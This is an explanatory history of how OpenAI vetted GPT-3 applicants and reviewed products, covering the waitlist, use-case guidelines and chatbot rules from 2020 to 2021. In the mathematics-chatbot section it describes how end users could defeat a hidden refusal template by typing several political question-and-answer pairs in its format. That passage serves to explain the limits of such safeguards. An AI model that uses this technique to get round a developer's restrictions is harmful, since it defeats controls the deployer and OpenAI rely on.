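# How OpenAI approved GPT-3 applications before launch, 2020 to 2021

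## Why OpenAI controlled what was built on GPT-3

GPT-3 is a language model, a program that continues a piece of text. The American company OpenAI described it in a paper in May 2020, and on 11 June it opened access to the model through its first commercial product, an interface that outside software could call over the internet. OpenAI kept the model on its own servers. A company that wanted to build on GPT-3 needed OpenAI's permission twice, first to get access and again before releasing its product to the public. The waitlist for access lasted until November 2021, and OpenAI continued to require approval of finished products for about a year after that.

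### Text in, text out

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reported that GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts. That was more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2, OpenAI's previous model. OpenAI trained GPT-3 only to predict the next token, or piece of text, from the text before it. GPT-3 could handle 2,048 tokens at a time, or roughly 1,500 words, by the rule of thumb in OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?* that a token is about three quarters of an English word.

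A user gives GPT-3 some text, called the prompt, and the model returns more text, called the completion. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis on how AI laboratories share their work, borrows an example from the GPT-3 paper. The prompt starts with the instruction "Translate English to French", gives "loutre de mer" as the translation of "sea otter", and ends with the word "cheese" and an arrow. The right completion is "fromage". GPT-3 was not trained specifically to translate, and with a different prompt the same model would answer trivia questions, correct grammar or write a news article that readers had trouble telling from a journalist's.

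GPT-3 changed how people used language models. As Brown and colleagues explain, the usual method was to train a general model further on thousands, sometimes hundreds of thousands, of examples of a single task. With GPT-3, a few lines of ordinary writing could be enough.

An application programming interface, or API, is a fixed way for one program to send requests to another. Uber, for example, uses Google's API to put maps in its app without seeing Google's navigation code. OpenAI's API took a prompt from a developer's program, ran GPT-3 on OpenAI's machines and sent back a completion. OpenAI (2020) described this as a "text in, text out" interface in the launch post. People could also try prompts by hand in the Playground, a web page with a text box. Developers built products on the API for end users, who might well type things into them that the developers had never thought of.

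### Harms that nobody could list in advance

GPT-3 could be used for harm in many more ways than a program that only translates. The paper that introduced it, "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", warned that powerful language models could assist any socially harmful activity that depends on generating text, including misinformation, spam, phishing, abuse of legal and governmental processes, fraudulent student essays and the cover stories con artists use to get information from people. It also warned that malicious uses are hard to anticipate because they often involve using a model in a setting its makers didn't intend.

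There was little evidence of actual misuse. The same researchers had been watching forums where people discuss disinformation, malware and computer fraud. They found a good deal of talk about misuse after GPT-2 came out in 2019, but less experimentation since then and no successful deployments. Professional threat analysts told them that state-backed groups had not discernibly changed their operations either. Part of the reason was that the models were unreliable. A disinformation bot that writes nonsense one time in a hundred still needs a person to check its output. The researchers expected better models to remove that obstacle eventually, so the case for control in 2020 rested on a forecast rather than on recorded harms.

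Researchers elsewhere had no complete list of the ways large language models could be used or misused. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), the report of a workshop on GPT-3, left open whether to worry more about low-grade spam from businesses or persuasive propaganda from states. It also left open what tests could show that a model was safe for a particular context. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) cited the workshop for the view that the possible uses and misuses of such models are difficult to scope.

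Because OpenAI could not foresee every consequence of launching the API, it began with a private beta, open only to developers it had admitted. OpenAI was most wary of open-ended applications, which let end users generate large amounts of text on any subject with their own prompts. In the extreme case, a developer could put a text box online that sent whatever people typed straight to GPT-3, and OpenAI's choice of developers would then do little to control who used the model.

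### What went differently with GPT-2

OpenAI had faced the same uncertainty a year earlier, with fewer ways to deal with it. When it announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it withheld the full model's weights, the parameter values that let anyone with suitable hardware run the model. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed misleading news, impersonation, faked social media posts and spam as possible uses of the model, along with "other applications we can't yet anticipate".

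OpenAI then published GPT-2 in steps, which it called staged release. It began with a version with 124 million parameters, followed by one with 355 million in May and one with 774 million in August, leaving time after each to look for problems. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. In November it published the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse up to that point, though its partners at the Middlebury Institute, an American graduate school, had shown that further training could make GPT-2 generate extremist propaganda.

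If serious abuse had come to light the following month, OpenAI could have done nothing about copies people had already downloaded. People who download weights can keep them, share them and retrain them to remove any built-in safeguards. Shevlane connects this to a dilemma David Collingridge described in 1980: society usually learns what a technology does only after it has spread too far to withdraw. Staged release slowed the spread, but OpenAI still could not reverse any stage. Through an API, OpenAI could monitor how people used the model and cut off their access. But Shevlane notes that banning a use OpenAI had previously allowed would disrupt paying customers.

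OpenAI's control also depended on nobody else releasing an equivalent model openly, and GPT-3's size made it harder to replicate. By Shevlane's count, open replications overtook the staged release of GPT-2 within four to seven months. An OpenAI employee told him that the head start on GPT-3 was "a year, at best", which proved to be an underestimate. In February 2022, about two years after OpenAI trained GPT-3, the research collective EleutherAI released an open model of the same kind with 20 billion parameters, roughly a ninth as many as GPT-3.

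### Safety or revenue

OpenAI gave three reasons for selling access to GPT-3 instead of publishing it. Sales would help pay for the company's research, safety and policy work. The models were so expensive to run that few organisations besides large companies could have used published weights, whereas an API would let small businesses use the models too. And because OpenAI could not predict what people would build, it felt "inherently safer" to widen access over time than to release a model and be unable to adjust access later. OpenAI revised the post that gave these reasons in September 2020, but the argument about misuse dates from the launch, when it appeared in VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research*.

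OpenAI was right about running costs. Connor Leahy, a leading member of EleutherAI, told Shevlane that the hardware to run GPT-3 would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. But this was a reason to offer an API, not to withhold the weights, since OpenAI could have offered an API and released the weights too. Only the other two reasons required OpenAI to keep the model to itself. In a later comment to a US government agency about the decision, OpenAI (2024) cited revenue and misuse but not running costs.

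How much each of those two reasons mattered is harder to establish. The best evidence comes from OpenAI staff whom Shevlane interviewed and quotes under pseudonyms. "Cameron" recalled that the API began around January 2020 as a tool for OpenAI's own researchers, who had noticed that they learned more about their big models when more colleagues could play with them. Fairly soon, staff realised that it might be good enough to sell. Cameron mentioned the agreement with Microsoft, which had invested $1 billion in 2019, and "a slight incentive to try and make some money". On this account, OpenAI did not create the API as a safety measure. A second employee, "Robin", did see it that way in retrospect, and described putting models behind an API as "unfinished business from GPT-2". Shevlane writes that the approach may have been mainly a business strategy, with the protection against misuse as a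 bonus.

Some events around the launch fit the commercial reading. OpenAI licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for Microsoft's own products in September 2020 (OpenAI, 2020). The publicity around the API also fits, since a product needs people to hear about it. Cameron told Shevlane that the researchers had delayed the GPT-3 paper and deliberately made it dull, partly out of concern about speeding up the race towards more powerful AI. But the API drew attention to GPT-3 within weeks, as early users posted demonstrations online and worldwide searches for "GPT-3" peaked in late July.

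Revenue alone does not explain the approval rules, though. OpenAI lost or postponed business whenever it refused or delayed an application, and Robin told Shevlane that, as far as Robin knew, such hands-on review was rare among companies with APIs. Most likely, OpenAI made GPT-3 a product for commercial reasons but set many of the terms of sale because it was worried about misuse. These motives overlap, since a scandal over spam or propaganda would also have hurt its business.

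### Structured access

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) named the general approach of letting people use an AI system through a controlled interaction without giving them a copy. The controls are meant to prevent harmful use and to stop users from escaping the restrictions by modifying or rebuilding the system. Shevlane compares structured access to a keycard that opens only certain rooms in a building, and gives GPT-3 as an early example. GPT-2 does not qualify, because OpenAI could only choose which files to publish, and a smaller model is worse at nearly everything, including good uses.

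Shevlane distinguishes controls on use that are built into the software from those applied when people request access. For example, a developer that does not want its model to diagnose illnesses could remove medical text from the training data, which is a software control. It could instead use a procedural control, asking people what they want the model for and turning away anyone planning a diagnosis tool. The model could then still answer medical questions for people with harmless reasons to ask.

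OpenAI used both kinds of control. Its content filter was a software control, a free classifier that labelled text as safe, sensitive or unsafe. Developers could add software controls of their own. In one of Shevlane's examples, a mathematics chatbot inserts each end user's question into a hidden template. The template contains a few mathematics questions with answers, then a question about a presidential election with a polite refusal, in the hope that GPT-3 will continue the pattern. OpenAI could in principle read the prompts as they arrived and notice if the developer later dropped the template.

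The procedural controls determined who could use the model and for what, and they relied on written rules. Cameron told Shevlane that it was very hard to draft a contract that let a researcher show GPT-3 to a few friends, which OpenAI did not mind, but barred the same researcher from projecting it behind a stage in London and asking it about Mohammed.

Finer control also led OpenAI to consider a wider range of risks. With GPT-2, the company could only publish the model or withhold it, and discussion centred on fake text spreading online. The rules for GPT-3 came to cover uses such as sorting tweets by political sentiment and extracting personal information from data. Shevlane thinks the new means of control prompted much of this change, since GPT-2 could probably have done many of the same tasks. He acknowledges that GPT-3 was more capable and that OpenAI had had more time to think about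 the risks.

These controls left a private company deciding what others could build. Cameron told Shevlane that small companies should not be making such decisions, but that OpenAI had to in the absence of decent regulation. Shevlane defends the arrangement on the grounds that governments would find it easier to regulate one supplier than thousands of people with their own copies of the model. In 2020 that regulation was still hypothetical, and developers who disagreed with a ruling could complain only to OpenAI.

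### The two gates

Developers first had to request access and join a waitlist. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) described the private beta as a free two-month offer, but the beta ran for about seventeen months. Once admitted, developers could send prompts through the API or the Playground and build a prototype, but they could not yet launch it.

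Developers needed OpenAI's approval of the product itself before it went live, which meant serving the API's output to more than five people. OpenAI called this check a production review and later App Review; "pre-launch review" here refers to both. Staff compared each proposal with the use-case guidelines, OpenAI's published rules on which applications it would approve. They asked, among other things, how open-ended the product was and who its end users would be. They could also ask for changes, such as requiring end users to log in. A developer who launched without approval risked losing all access to GPT-3.

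## Getting access: the waitlist and the private beta

OpenAI announced the API on Twitter on 11 June 2020 and invited readers to "join our waitlist", in a tweet that AIhub reproduced. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI would admit only "qualified customers", and named eight companies and the Middlebury Institute that had tried the API before launch. Everyone else had to fill in a form and wait. Until then, they could use GPT-3 only through other people's products or with the help of someone who had access.

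### The first users

The launch announcement named four early partners. Algolia sells search tools to websites, and Quizlet makes study aids. The Next Web reported that Reddit, the discussion site, was exploring whether GPT-3 could help with content moderation. The fourth partner was the Middlebury Institute, whose researchers had already tested GPT-2 for extremist uses. OpenAI wanted outside academics to study how people might misuse the new models too.

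VentureBeat's longer list included Replika, a companion chatbot, and Casetext, a legal technology company. Fortune (2020) added Latitude, which made the text adventure game AI Dungeon. OpenAI does not seem to have explained how it chose these partners.

OpenAI began admitting people from the waitlist about a month later. In July, MIT Technology Review reported in *OpenAI's new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless* that OpenAI had started "drip-feeding" the software to selected applicants the week before. *GPT-3 demos*, an issue of the newsletter Dynamically Typed from that summer, also describes a few companies and researchers getting access first, followed by invitations to people on the waitlist over several weeks.

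### The application

Flowrite, a startup building a tool for writing emails, applied in autumn 2020 and reproduced the application's main question in *How we got access to GPT-3 in 5 days* (2020). OpenAI asked applicants to describe briefly how they might use the API, or to describe their current product if they were unsure. It also invited "initial thoughts" about benefits and risks. Flowrite's answer was about 200 words long.

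Garg, a developer who applied twice, mentions in *How to get access to OpenAI GPT-3 API?* that the application form had fields for a name and email address and a choice between building a new product and adding GPT-3 to an existing one. Researchers had a separate form. According to Educative's programming course *Accessing the OpenAI API*, applicants also had to describe their background. Applicants did not need a working product, and Garg told readers that they did not have to build the idea they put on the form.

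OpenAI staff then read the applications. In July 2020 OpenAI wrote that it had "individually vetted" the beta's users, and ITPro's *OpenAI tool previously thought 'too dangerous' for the public goes generally available* later described the vetting as manual. It is unclear which team did this work or whether anyone checked applicants' identities.

OpenAI does not seem to have published its selection criteria either. Flowrite guessed that it favoured ideas that could bring in substantial revenue, do some good in society or help improve the API. Garg thought, from his own experience and conversations with other applicants, that an email address at a company or personal domain helped. These are the impressions of applicants who got in, and people with weaker ideas or less luck had less reason to write guides.

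### Ways round the queue

Waiting times varied widely. Garg's July 2020 application never got him access, but when he applied again in January 2021, he got it the next day. By then he was advising people to follow up with OpenAI if they had waited more than a week, though he noted that many were complaining online of waits of weeks or months. There is no reliable average, and no count of how many people OpenAI turned down.

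Flowrite got access in five days. Its founders had seen tweets suggesting that emailing Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, could speed things up, so they wrote to him and several of his colleagues. They also posed for a photo with a flipchart on which they had drawn their affection for the company. They believed that getting noticed this way worked. They launched their product five weeks after getting access.

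Some researchers used similar shortcuts. Shevlane saw one researcher complain on Twitter that everybody else seemed to have access, then thank OpenAI's chief technology officer the next day for providing it. Shevlane got his own access after asking someone at OpenAI for an interview. Personal contact could evidently help an application, which favoured people who knew OpenAI's staff or were confident enough to write to them. It may also have given staff a better idea of an applicant than 200 words on a form, but nothing suggests that they used these exchanges as a safety check.

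### Safety vetting and scarce computing power

OpenAI said it limited access for safety, because vetting users reduced the odds of misuse while it learned more about the API. In late August 2020, the technology site ZDNet, which Flowrite quotes, reported that OpenAI had received tens of thousands of applications and was being "judicious about access" while it learned what the models could do in the real world. OpenAI dropped the waitlist in November 2021, citing better safeguards.

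The evidence that OpenAI also lacked computing power is indirect. Its models were expensive to run and the beta was free for the first two months, so every new user initially cost it money. It also set quotas on how much each user could generate. Cameron, the pseudonymous OpenAI employee, told Shevlane that one research group with free access became the API's "third biggest customer for a couple of weeks". OpenAI had to tell the group how much its experiments were costing.

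Quotas had a safety purpose too. Shevlane writes that they made it harder to misuse GPT-3 on a large scale or to train a rival model on its output. They also let OpenAI ration its computing power without vetting anyone. If limited hardware had been the only problem, OpenAI could have admitted people in the order they applied and would have had little reason to ask them about risks.

Staff time was probably a limit as well. Tens of thousands of developers were building on the API by 25 March 2021, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021). Even 20,000 admissions since mid-July would average about 80 a day, including weekends. Some of those developers may have shared a company's account, but at anything like that rate most reviews must have been short. Garg's overnight approval is consistent with this. So safety best explains why OpenAI restricted access, but how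 long each person waited may have depended more on the backlog, or on whom they emailed.

### The academic access programme

Academics could apply for free use of the API through a separate programme. In an update to its launch post on 18 September 2020, OpenAI said it was starting with "a very limited number of researchers" and already had results from partners at the Middlebury Institute, the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. It had tens of thousands of applicants and was giving priority to work on fairness and representation, which includes whether a model describes some groups of people worse than others.

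That number is surprisingly high for an academic programme. It matches the round figure ZDNet had reported a few weeks earlier for all API applications, so OpenAI may have been counting some of the same people twice, but it did not publish a breakdown.

The application form, which Shevlane quotes, listed four areas besides fairness and representation: robustness (how reliably the model performs under varied conditions), "model exploration" (the search for abilities nobody had yet noticed), interdisciplinary research, and the potential for misuse. Applicants could also suggest their own topics.

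Cameron later told Shevlane in an interview that more than 15 universities were on the platform. Some had a senior academic responsible for ten researchers on ten different projects, so OpenAI was leaving much of the choice of research to them. Shevlane dates the interview to November 2021 but also places it four months after the beta began, which points to 2020. He had the impression that many other researchers had access without going through the programme.

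Free access had limits. "Frankie", another of Shevlane's interviewees, described working with a student who had to choose which experiments to run on the largest model and use up the month's quota before it reset. It isn't clear whether they belonged to the academic programme.

In *GPT-3, Bloviator*, published by MIT Technology Review in August 2020, Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis wrote that OpenAI had put them off "indefinitely despite repeated requests" while giving the media wide access. They called this a serious breach of scientific ethics. Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, both doubted that language models understood the text they produced.

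Thousands of other people were also waiting, so the delay does not prove that OpenAI was shutting out its critics. But OpenAI clearly was not admitting people in the order they applied, and without published criteria it would have had trouble showing that it treated critics fairly.

OpenAI still subsidises outside research. According to its *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, researchers can apply for up to $1,000 in API credits, valid for 12 months.

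### What admitted users could do

Admitted developers could experiment in the Playground and build prototypes without further approval from OpenAI, as long as no more than five people used each prototype. Colleagues and people invited to a private test counted towards the five, according to *Going live*, a chapter of a programming manual published by Packt.

A separate policy covered sharing GPT-3's output with other people, and OpenAI changed it at least twice. The wording of the earliest rules is uncertain, but they were stricter than the version that Justin MacFayden, a lawyer and legal technology entrepreneur, discussed in Law Insider's *OpenAI's Terms of Service* about a year and a half after the launch, around the end of 2021. OpenAI described that version as "slightly more permissive" than before.

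In that version, OpenAI referred people who posted frequently on social media, but not those who posted occasionally, to its pre-launch review. Developers could give live demonstrations to fewer than 25 people from different organisations, or to any number from a single organisation. They could not record these demonstrations, and had to explain that OpenAI had not yet approved the application for launch. Researchers needed OpenAI's permission before publishing certain work. MacFayden thought OpenAI could not enforce the limits on private demonstrations, since it could hardly know who was in the room.

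The version that survives on OpenAI's website, the *Sharing & publication policy*, is even later. It has no date, but it mentions the Moderation endpoint, a tool for checking text that OpenAI introduced in 2022. The policy generally allows people to post outputs, stream their use of the model and demonstrate it to groups, with no limit on audience size. They must manually review each output before sharing it or while streaming, put their own name or their company's on it, and make it unmistakable that AI generated the text.

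Anyone who publishes a book or story written partly with the API must explain the AI's part in it, for example in a foreword. OpenAI supplied a stock sentence for this, which was already in the version MacFayden read. The requirement to review every output by hand may be newer, so OpenAI may not have imposed it in 2020.

### Access through someone else

Vetting applicants could keep out people who admitted to a harmful plan. It also limited the number of users and let OpenAI close a specific account if something went wrong. But OpenAI judged applicants before they had built anything, and an admitted user could run prompts for someone OpenAI had never vetted.

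Marcus and Davis tested GPT-3 through Douglas Summers-Stay, a colleague who had access and ran their tests for them in August 2020. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* reports 157 of these tests. Whatever OpenAI's reason for keeping the two critics waiting, they were still able to study the model and publish what they found.

Liam Porr, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, used the same route to publish GPT-3's writing as if a person had written it. TechTalks' *An AI-written blog highlights bad human judgment on GPT-3* (2020) reports that he had no access and found a PhD student who did. Porr wrote the headline and opening of each blog post, and the PhD student ran them through GPT-3. Porr then chose the best result and published it under the name "Adolos" with very little editing. The first post, about overthinking and productivity, reached the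 top of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. The blog gained 26,000 views and 60 subscribers in one week.

Porr's case shows that the waitlist could not confine GPT-3 to the people OpenAI had chosen. Porr told Shevlane that he published about one post a day for two weeks. He then stopped by choice, without OpenAI stepping in. The visitor numbers are not evidence that 26,000 people took GPT-3 for a human writer, because Porr wrote the headlines that people clicked on and threw away the weaker drafts, and many visitors may have read only a few lines.

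OpenAI would have struggled to catch Porr from the text alone because, as he pointed out to Shevlane, a self-help article looks like an ordinary use of the API. The problem was that he had published it without saying that GPT-3 wrote it, and OpenAI could not see that from the prompts. Cameron said that OpenAI responded partly by telling developers much more about what was and wasn't appropriate.

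Better guidance would not deter someone who meant to deceive OpenAI from the start. "Alexis", another of Shevlane's interviewees, thought it would not be hard to pose as a researcher studying fake news while secretly running "a fake news factory on the side" with the same account. A quota might limit such a factory's output, but Porr needed only enough text for one blog post a day.

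## How OpenAI sorted proposed uses

A developer with a working prototype had to tell OpenAI what the product did and who would use it. In the FAQ under its launch post, OpenAI listed five questions that its staff asked in a production review: whether OpenAI currently supported this kind of use, how open-ended the product was, how risky it was, how the developer planned to deal with misuse, and who the end users were.

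OpenAI published these questions in an update on 18 September 2020, three months after the launch. A copy of the FAQ that a blog reposted on 31 July does not include them or mention open-endedness or a mandatory review. In that earlier version, OpenAI said it would cut off uses that caused "physical or mental harm", such as harassment, intentional deception, radicalisation, spam and astroturfing (faking grassroots support). Business Insider quoted the same phrase when it covered the launch, so the wording probably dates from June. OpenAI may already have been reviewing products that summer, but the FAQ did not describe how.

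Under the September version, OpenAI would also end access for applications with "insufficient guardrails to limit misuse by end users", so a developer with good intentions could lose access because of what other people might do with the product. OpenAI had still been "developing usage guidelines" in July and had written them by September.

### The five questions

Staff used the use-case guidelines to decide whether OpenAI supported a use. A refusal was not necessarily final, because OpenAI expected to revise the guidelines. A reply in the forum thread *Content Completer requirements library* reproduces the FAQ from OpenAI's use-case documentation, in which OpenAI said it hoped to allow more uses as it developed new safeguards and gained experience. It also wanted to work with a handful of developers who had expertise in riskier fields.

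OpenAI took a broad view of harm when judging risk. The programming manual *Exploring GPT-3* (Tingiris, 2021) quotes its definition of safety as "Freedom from conditions that can cause physical, psychological, or social harm to people". OpenAI's examples of harm ranged from death and injury to distress and misinformation. Because the definition included social harm, OpenAI could object to a product that would not injure any particular person. Shevlane lists medical diagnosis, classifying people by protected characteristics such as race, and writing articles to rank well in search engines among the uses that OpenAI came to treat as risky.

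In the forum thread *Successful Pre-launch Review Request examples?*, a developer asked whether reviewers cared less about originality than about the likelihood of abuse. A reply, apparently from OpenAI's staff, confirmed that they did and said that the main purpose of the review was safety.

OpenAI's review form asked about misuse and suggested safeguards such as filters, human checks, limits on how fast end users could send requests, and telling people that AI had generated the text. OpenAI also supplied some safety tools itself. Cameron, the pseudonymous OpenAI employee, told Shevlane that if OpenAI assumed its developers were "well-intentioned but lazy", it could extend its control by giving them tools that were both safe and useful. Such tools would do little about a developer with bad intentions, who could still write a convincing plan for the form.

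The form listed businesses, research labs, entrepreneurs and academics as examples of end users. OpenAI also asked for the terms of any free trial. It did not explain why, but a free trial can open a product to people who have not signed a contract or given payment details.

OpenAI published no formula for combining the answers, which depended on one another. For instance, a tool that summarises a company's own reports for its staff is less risky than the same tool on a public website, where anyone can paste in any text.

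### Why open-endedness counted for so much

OpenAI called open-endedness "one key factor" in its decisions. In an open-ended product, the end user chooses the task, and the developer may not know what it is.

That made the other questions very hard to answer. Staff can assess a program that extracts keywords from a passage because it has one use, but a blank text box connected to GPT-3 has as many uses as GPT-3 itself, including every use that OpenAI would refuse if proposed separately. Shevlane points out that a product giving people full access to the model would bypass OpenAI's other controls. For example, OpenAI could reject a tool for writing propaganda, and people could then write propaganda with an approved text box.

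Chatbots raised a similar problem because a conversation can turn to any subject. According to one answer in the forum thread *Is it allowed if I use the API for an open-ended Conversational AI?*, one reason for refusing them was the danger that they would stray into medical or legal advice.

OpenAI let people it had admitted type anything into the Playground, but it resisted letting developers offer the same open-ended use to the public, whom it had not vetted and could not easily identify. This restriction limited GPT-3's main attraction, which was that people could give it a new task in a few lines of ordinary writing.

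### Ways to make a product safer

Developers could improve their chances of approval by narrowing the product. In September 2020 OpenAI listed seven constraints that could make a text-generating application safer: a human in the loop, restrictions on end users, post-processing of outputs, content filtering, limits on input and output length, active monitoring, and limits on topic.

Having a human in the loop means a person checks the text before anyone acts on it. For example, an email tool might draft a message for the end user to read and send. This helps when GPT-3 writes something false or offensive, unless the person checking the text wants to deceive the recipient.

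Restricting end users works better against deliberate abuse. If people have to log in, the developer can trace misuse to an account and close it. Monitoring helps the developer find that account, though usually after someone has used it to generate some harmful text.

The developer's program can filter or post-process a completion before it reaches the end user, by discarding it, shortening it or replacing it with a standard message. OpenAI's content filter helped with this, but a filter that checks only the text would probably have let through material such as Liam Porr's self-help posts.

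Length limits made it harder to produce whole articles. OpenAI initially saw such articles as a major threat because earlier influence operations had used long misleading texts. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that a pilot study changed the company's view. Output limits had "little effect on policy violations", and short posts that boosted misleading content now seemed the greater risk. This finding undermines the case for length limits, one of the seven constraints, at least as a defence against propaganda.

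Limiting the topic reduces what the product can do. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* still recommends this kind of narrowing, advising developers to let end users choose from a menu where possible instead of typing freely, and to return an existing customer support article instead of writing a new answer. A product built this way is easy to assess, but it makes little use of GPT-3's ability to write.

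### Almost always, sometimes, never

By 2021, OpenAI's use-case guidelines divided applications into those it would almost always approve, those it would consider case by case, and those it did not allow. In January 2022, Shevlane gave an example of each: extracting keywords from a passage was generally safe, writing social media posts needed individual assessment, and spam was forbidden.

It is unclear when OpenAI introduced the bands. The change log in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) goes back only to 26 February 2021, when OpenAI clarified that it did not permit tweet and Instagram generators. On 12 March it added detailed requirements for case-by-case uses. On 15 November it revised the lists of almost-always-approved and disallowed uses and renamed the document "usage guidelines", so developers who quoted the "use case guidelines" on the forum were probably using an earlier version.

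*Exploring GPT-3*, a manual by Tingiris published in August 2021, shows readers how to build an app in the safest band. The app answers questions only from a file of answers they supply. The guidelines suggested that such an app was "Almost-always approvable" because it had a narrow scope and gave no open-ended responses. But the manual warns that approval was not guaranteed, since OpenAI judged every app individually.

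OpenAI set conditions on uses in the middle band. A developer in the forum thread *Confused with the use case guideline* quoted a rule that began "We sometimes approve summarizers". It applied to summarisers that accepted no more than a paragraph of input and used OpenAI's content filter to exclude unsafe text. The word "sometimes" meant OpenAI could still refuse a summariser that met both conditions, perhaps because of its subject or end users.

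The disallowed band covered some products with an obviously harmful purpose and others that most people would have used harmlessly. OpenAI ruled out applications that misled end users into thinking a human was replying, according to a reply in the thread *Is mention of OpenAI/GPT-3 mandatory for an approved app?*. Developers did not have to name GPT-3, but they had to make clear that no human had written the text. OpenAI also disallowed tools that wrote more than about two sentences on a topic of the end user's choosing, according to a rule that a developer quoted in *Content Completer requirements library*. A tool for writing a paragraph about gardening would break that rule if it could also write one about vaccines.

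Shevlane's summary of the prohibitions also includes political applications, adult content, targeted advertising, and products that dealt with people in sensitive settings such as psychiatry or credit checks. Developers could check the guidelines for these prohibitions, and Tingiris advised reading them before spending much time on an app.

### A chatbot for mathematics

OpenAI wanted to avoid open-ended chatbots, but its 2021 documentation indicated that it would probably accept a chatbot that answered only mathematics questions. A developer could build one with a hidden template, as in Shevlane's example, which is his own illustration and not a product that OpenAI reviewed.

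The template contains three questions with answers. The first two are about the name of the long side of a triangle, answered "The hypotenuse", and the mathematical term for a whole number, answered "An integer". The third is about who the Democratic candidate was in the 1996 US presidential election, and its answer is an apology explaining that the chatbot only answers questions about mathematics. The developer's program adds the end user's question below these examples, followed by the label "Answer:", and sends the whole text to GPT-3. The end user sees only what GPT-3 writes next.

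This works because GPT-3 continues text plausibly. If the end user asks for the capital of France, the examples make another apology a likely continuation. The template makes an off-topic answer less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the developer has not retrained the model or removed anything it learned about France.

The template contained only one example of a refusal, so the chatbot could misjudge questions near the limits of its subject. GPT-3 might answer a question about Isaac Newton's private life, or refuse one about the statistics of election polls. End users could also break the pattern on purpose by typing several political questions with full answers in the template's format, then adding another political question. GPT-3 would then have more examples of answering such questions than of refusing them. A limit on input length would leave less room for these added examples.

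The developer might also drop the template after getting approval. In March 2021 GPT-3 was generating an average of 4.5 billion words a day, far too many for people to read, so OpenAI needed automatic checks. Robin, another pseudonymous OpenAI employee, told Shevlane that the company could use software to check whether every query began with a certain prompt. Staff also sometimes got test accounts from developers and tried their products.

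By checking for the template, OpenAI would catch a developer who removed it but not an end user who got round it, since the template would still be there. To catch the end user, OpenAI would also have to examine the user's text or GPT-3's answer. It had at least one tool that might help in this case, a classifier for political text that Cameron described to Shevlane.

### What end users did with the products

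Staff judged a product's design before its release, but much of the harm it might do depended on how people then used it. A student could use the mathematics chatbot to cheat in an exam, even if it only ever discussed mathematics.

The game AI Dungeon posed a much more serious problem. Players typed what they wanted to happen and GPT-3 continued the story. In April 2021 it emerged that some players were generating sexual stories about children. Shevlane reports that OpenAI's monitoring detected this and that OpenAI asked the game's makers to add a filter. Robin told him that OpenAI had been ahead in watching for political content but was "somewhat surprised" by the sexual content.

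OpenAI later found the same weakness in its wider approach. In March 2022 it wrote that it had initially based its guidelines on risks it expected, such as misleading political content. It said it had since stopped hundreds of people or groups trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies. OpenAI had banned spam from the start but misjudged how common it would be. It did not report how many of those it stopped were using products it had approved.

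Shevlane answers part of this objection in arguing for the API. OpenAI could ask whether a specific application of GPT-3 seemed beneficial or harmful, instead of making one decision about the whole model as it had with GPT-2. Shevlane calls this "risk disaggregation". Developers helped by turning a general model into products with a limited purpose and bringing them to OpenAI one at a time.

Staff reviewing a keyword extractor only had to consider how someone might abuse one, not everything people might do with GPT-3. If they misjudged the risk, OpenAI could restrict that application and leave the others running. Shevlane acknowledges that this approach depends on how well OpenAI can explain the distinctions it draws and monitor whether people respect them.

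The argument is strongest for products that do one narrow thing and weaker for writing tools, because the same well-written paragraph can go into a charity appeal or a scam. Approving the design of a writing tool does little to determine how people will use it, so OpenAI also needed rules about the text itself. OpenAI (2021) set out these rules in November 2021, prohibiting categories such as hate, harassment and political campaigning in any application. In October 2022, according to its change log, OpenAI moved to an "outcomes-based approach".

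## Restrictions on chatbots and social media tools

OpenAI restricted chatbots and social media tools more tightly than most other products. A chatbot might write something harmful to its user, and a social media tool could also affect people who had not chosen to use GPT-3 and might not realise they were reading its output.

### The rule for chatbots

A chatbot needed a "clear business or user-value purpose", according to a reply, apparently from OpenAI's staff, in the forum thread *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots*. A customer service bot that answers questions about deliveries or a chatbot that answers only mathematics questions would presumably qualify, but a bot that talks to anyone about anything would not.

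Developers in the thread also complained that OpenAI did not allow chatbots to discuss certain topics or give "non-platonic" replies, which presumably covered flirting and romance as well as sex. The developer who started the thread found the rules arbitrary, and wrote that their product was half built when OpenAI stopped allowing it. Before the API launched, OpenAI had let the makers of Replika, a companion chatbot, try it.

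Staff answered the complaint with a list of risks from OpenAI's documentation. A chatbot might give a wrong answer to someone who asks whether they are having a medical emergency. It might persuade people to believe harmful things about a group, or to attack someone. It might distress people by encouraging self-harm, gambling or drug use, or by damaging their self-esteem. If a developer connected GPT-3 to machinery, an unexpected output could injure people or damage property or the environment.

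Most of the list applies to GPT-3 in general, and the risk from machinery has little to do with conversation, so the list doesn't fully explain why chatbots needed stricter rules than other products. One reason is that people can change the subject of a conversation at any time. Another is the risk of "people becoming attached", which one answer mentions in the thread *Is it allowed if I use the API for an open-ended Conversational AI?* Someone attached to a chatbot may be more likely to follow its advice, including bad advice.

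Another developer in the chatbot thread described a general-knowledge chatbot that their team had built to play with, leaving OpenAI's content filter off. The bot gave good answers to questions such as which places to visit in Hawaii. But when the team asked whether using a certain racist word was racist, it answered no, even after they reworded the question several times. It also defended using a second racist word for a particular race. The developer thought this might be why OpenAI approved only certain kinds of chatbot.

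This test supports filtering chatbots' output more than it supports restricting their purposes, but the filter was crude. Justin MacFayden, the lawyer who discussed OpenAI's terms for Law Insider, generated about 50 outputs and found that the filter flagged almost all of them, though perhaps only two were objectionable. If his results were typical, a chatbot that discarded everything the filter flagged could hardly have held a conversation. A developer could discard only text with the worst label, "unsafe", but would then let through more text that the filter could not classify with confidence.

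### Games, romance and reputation

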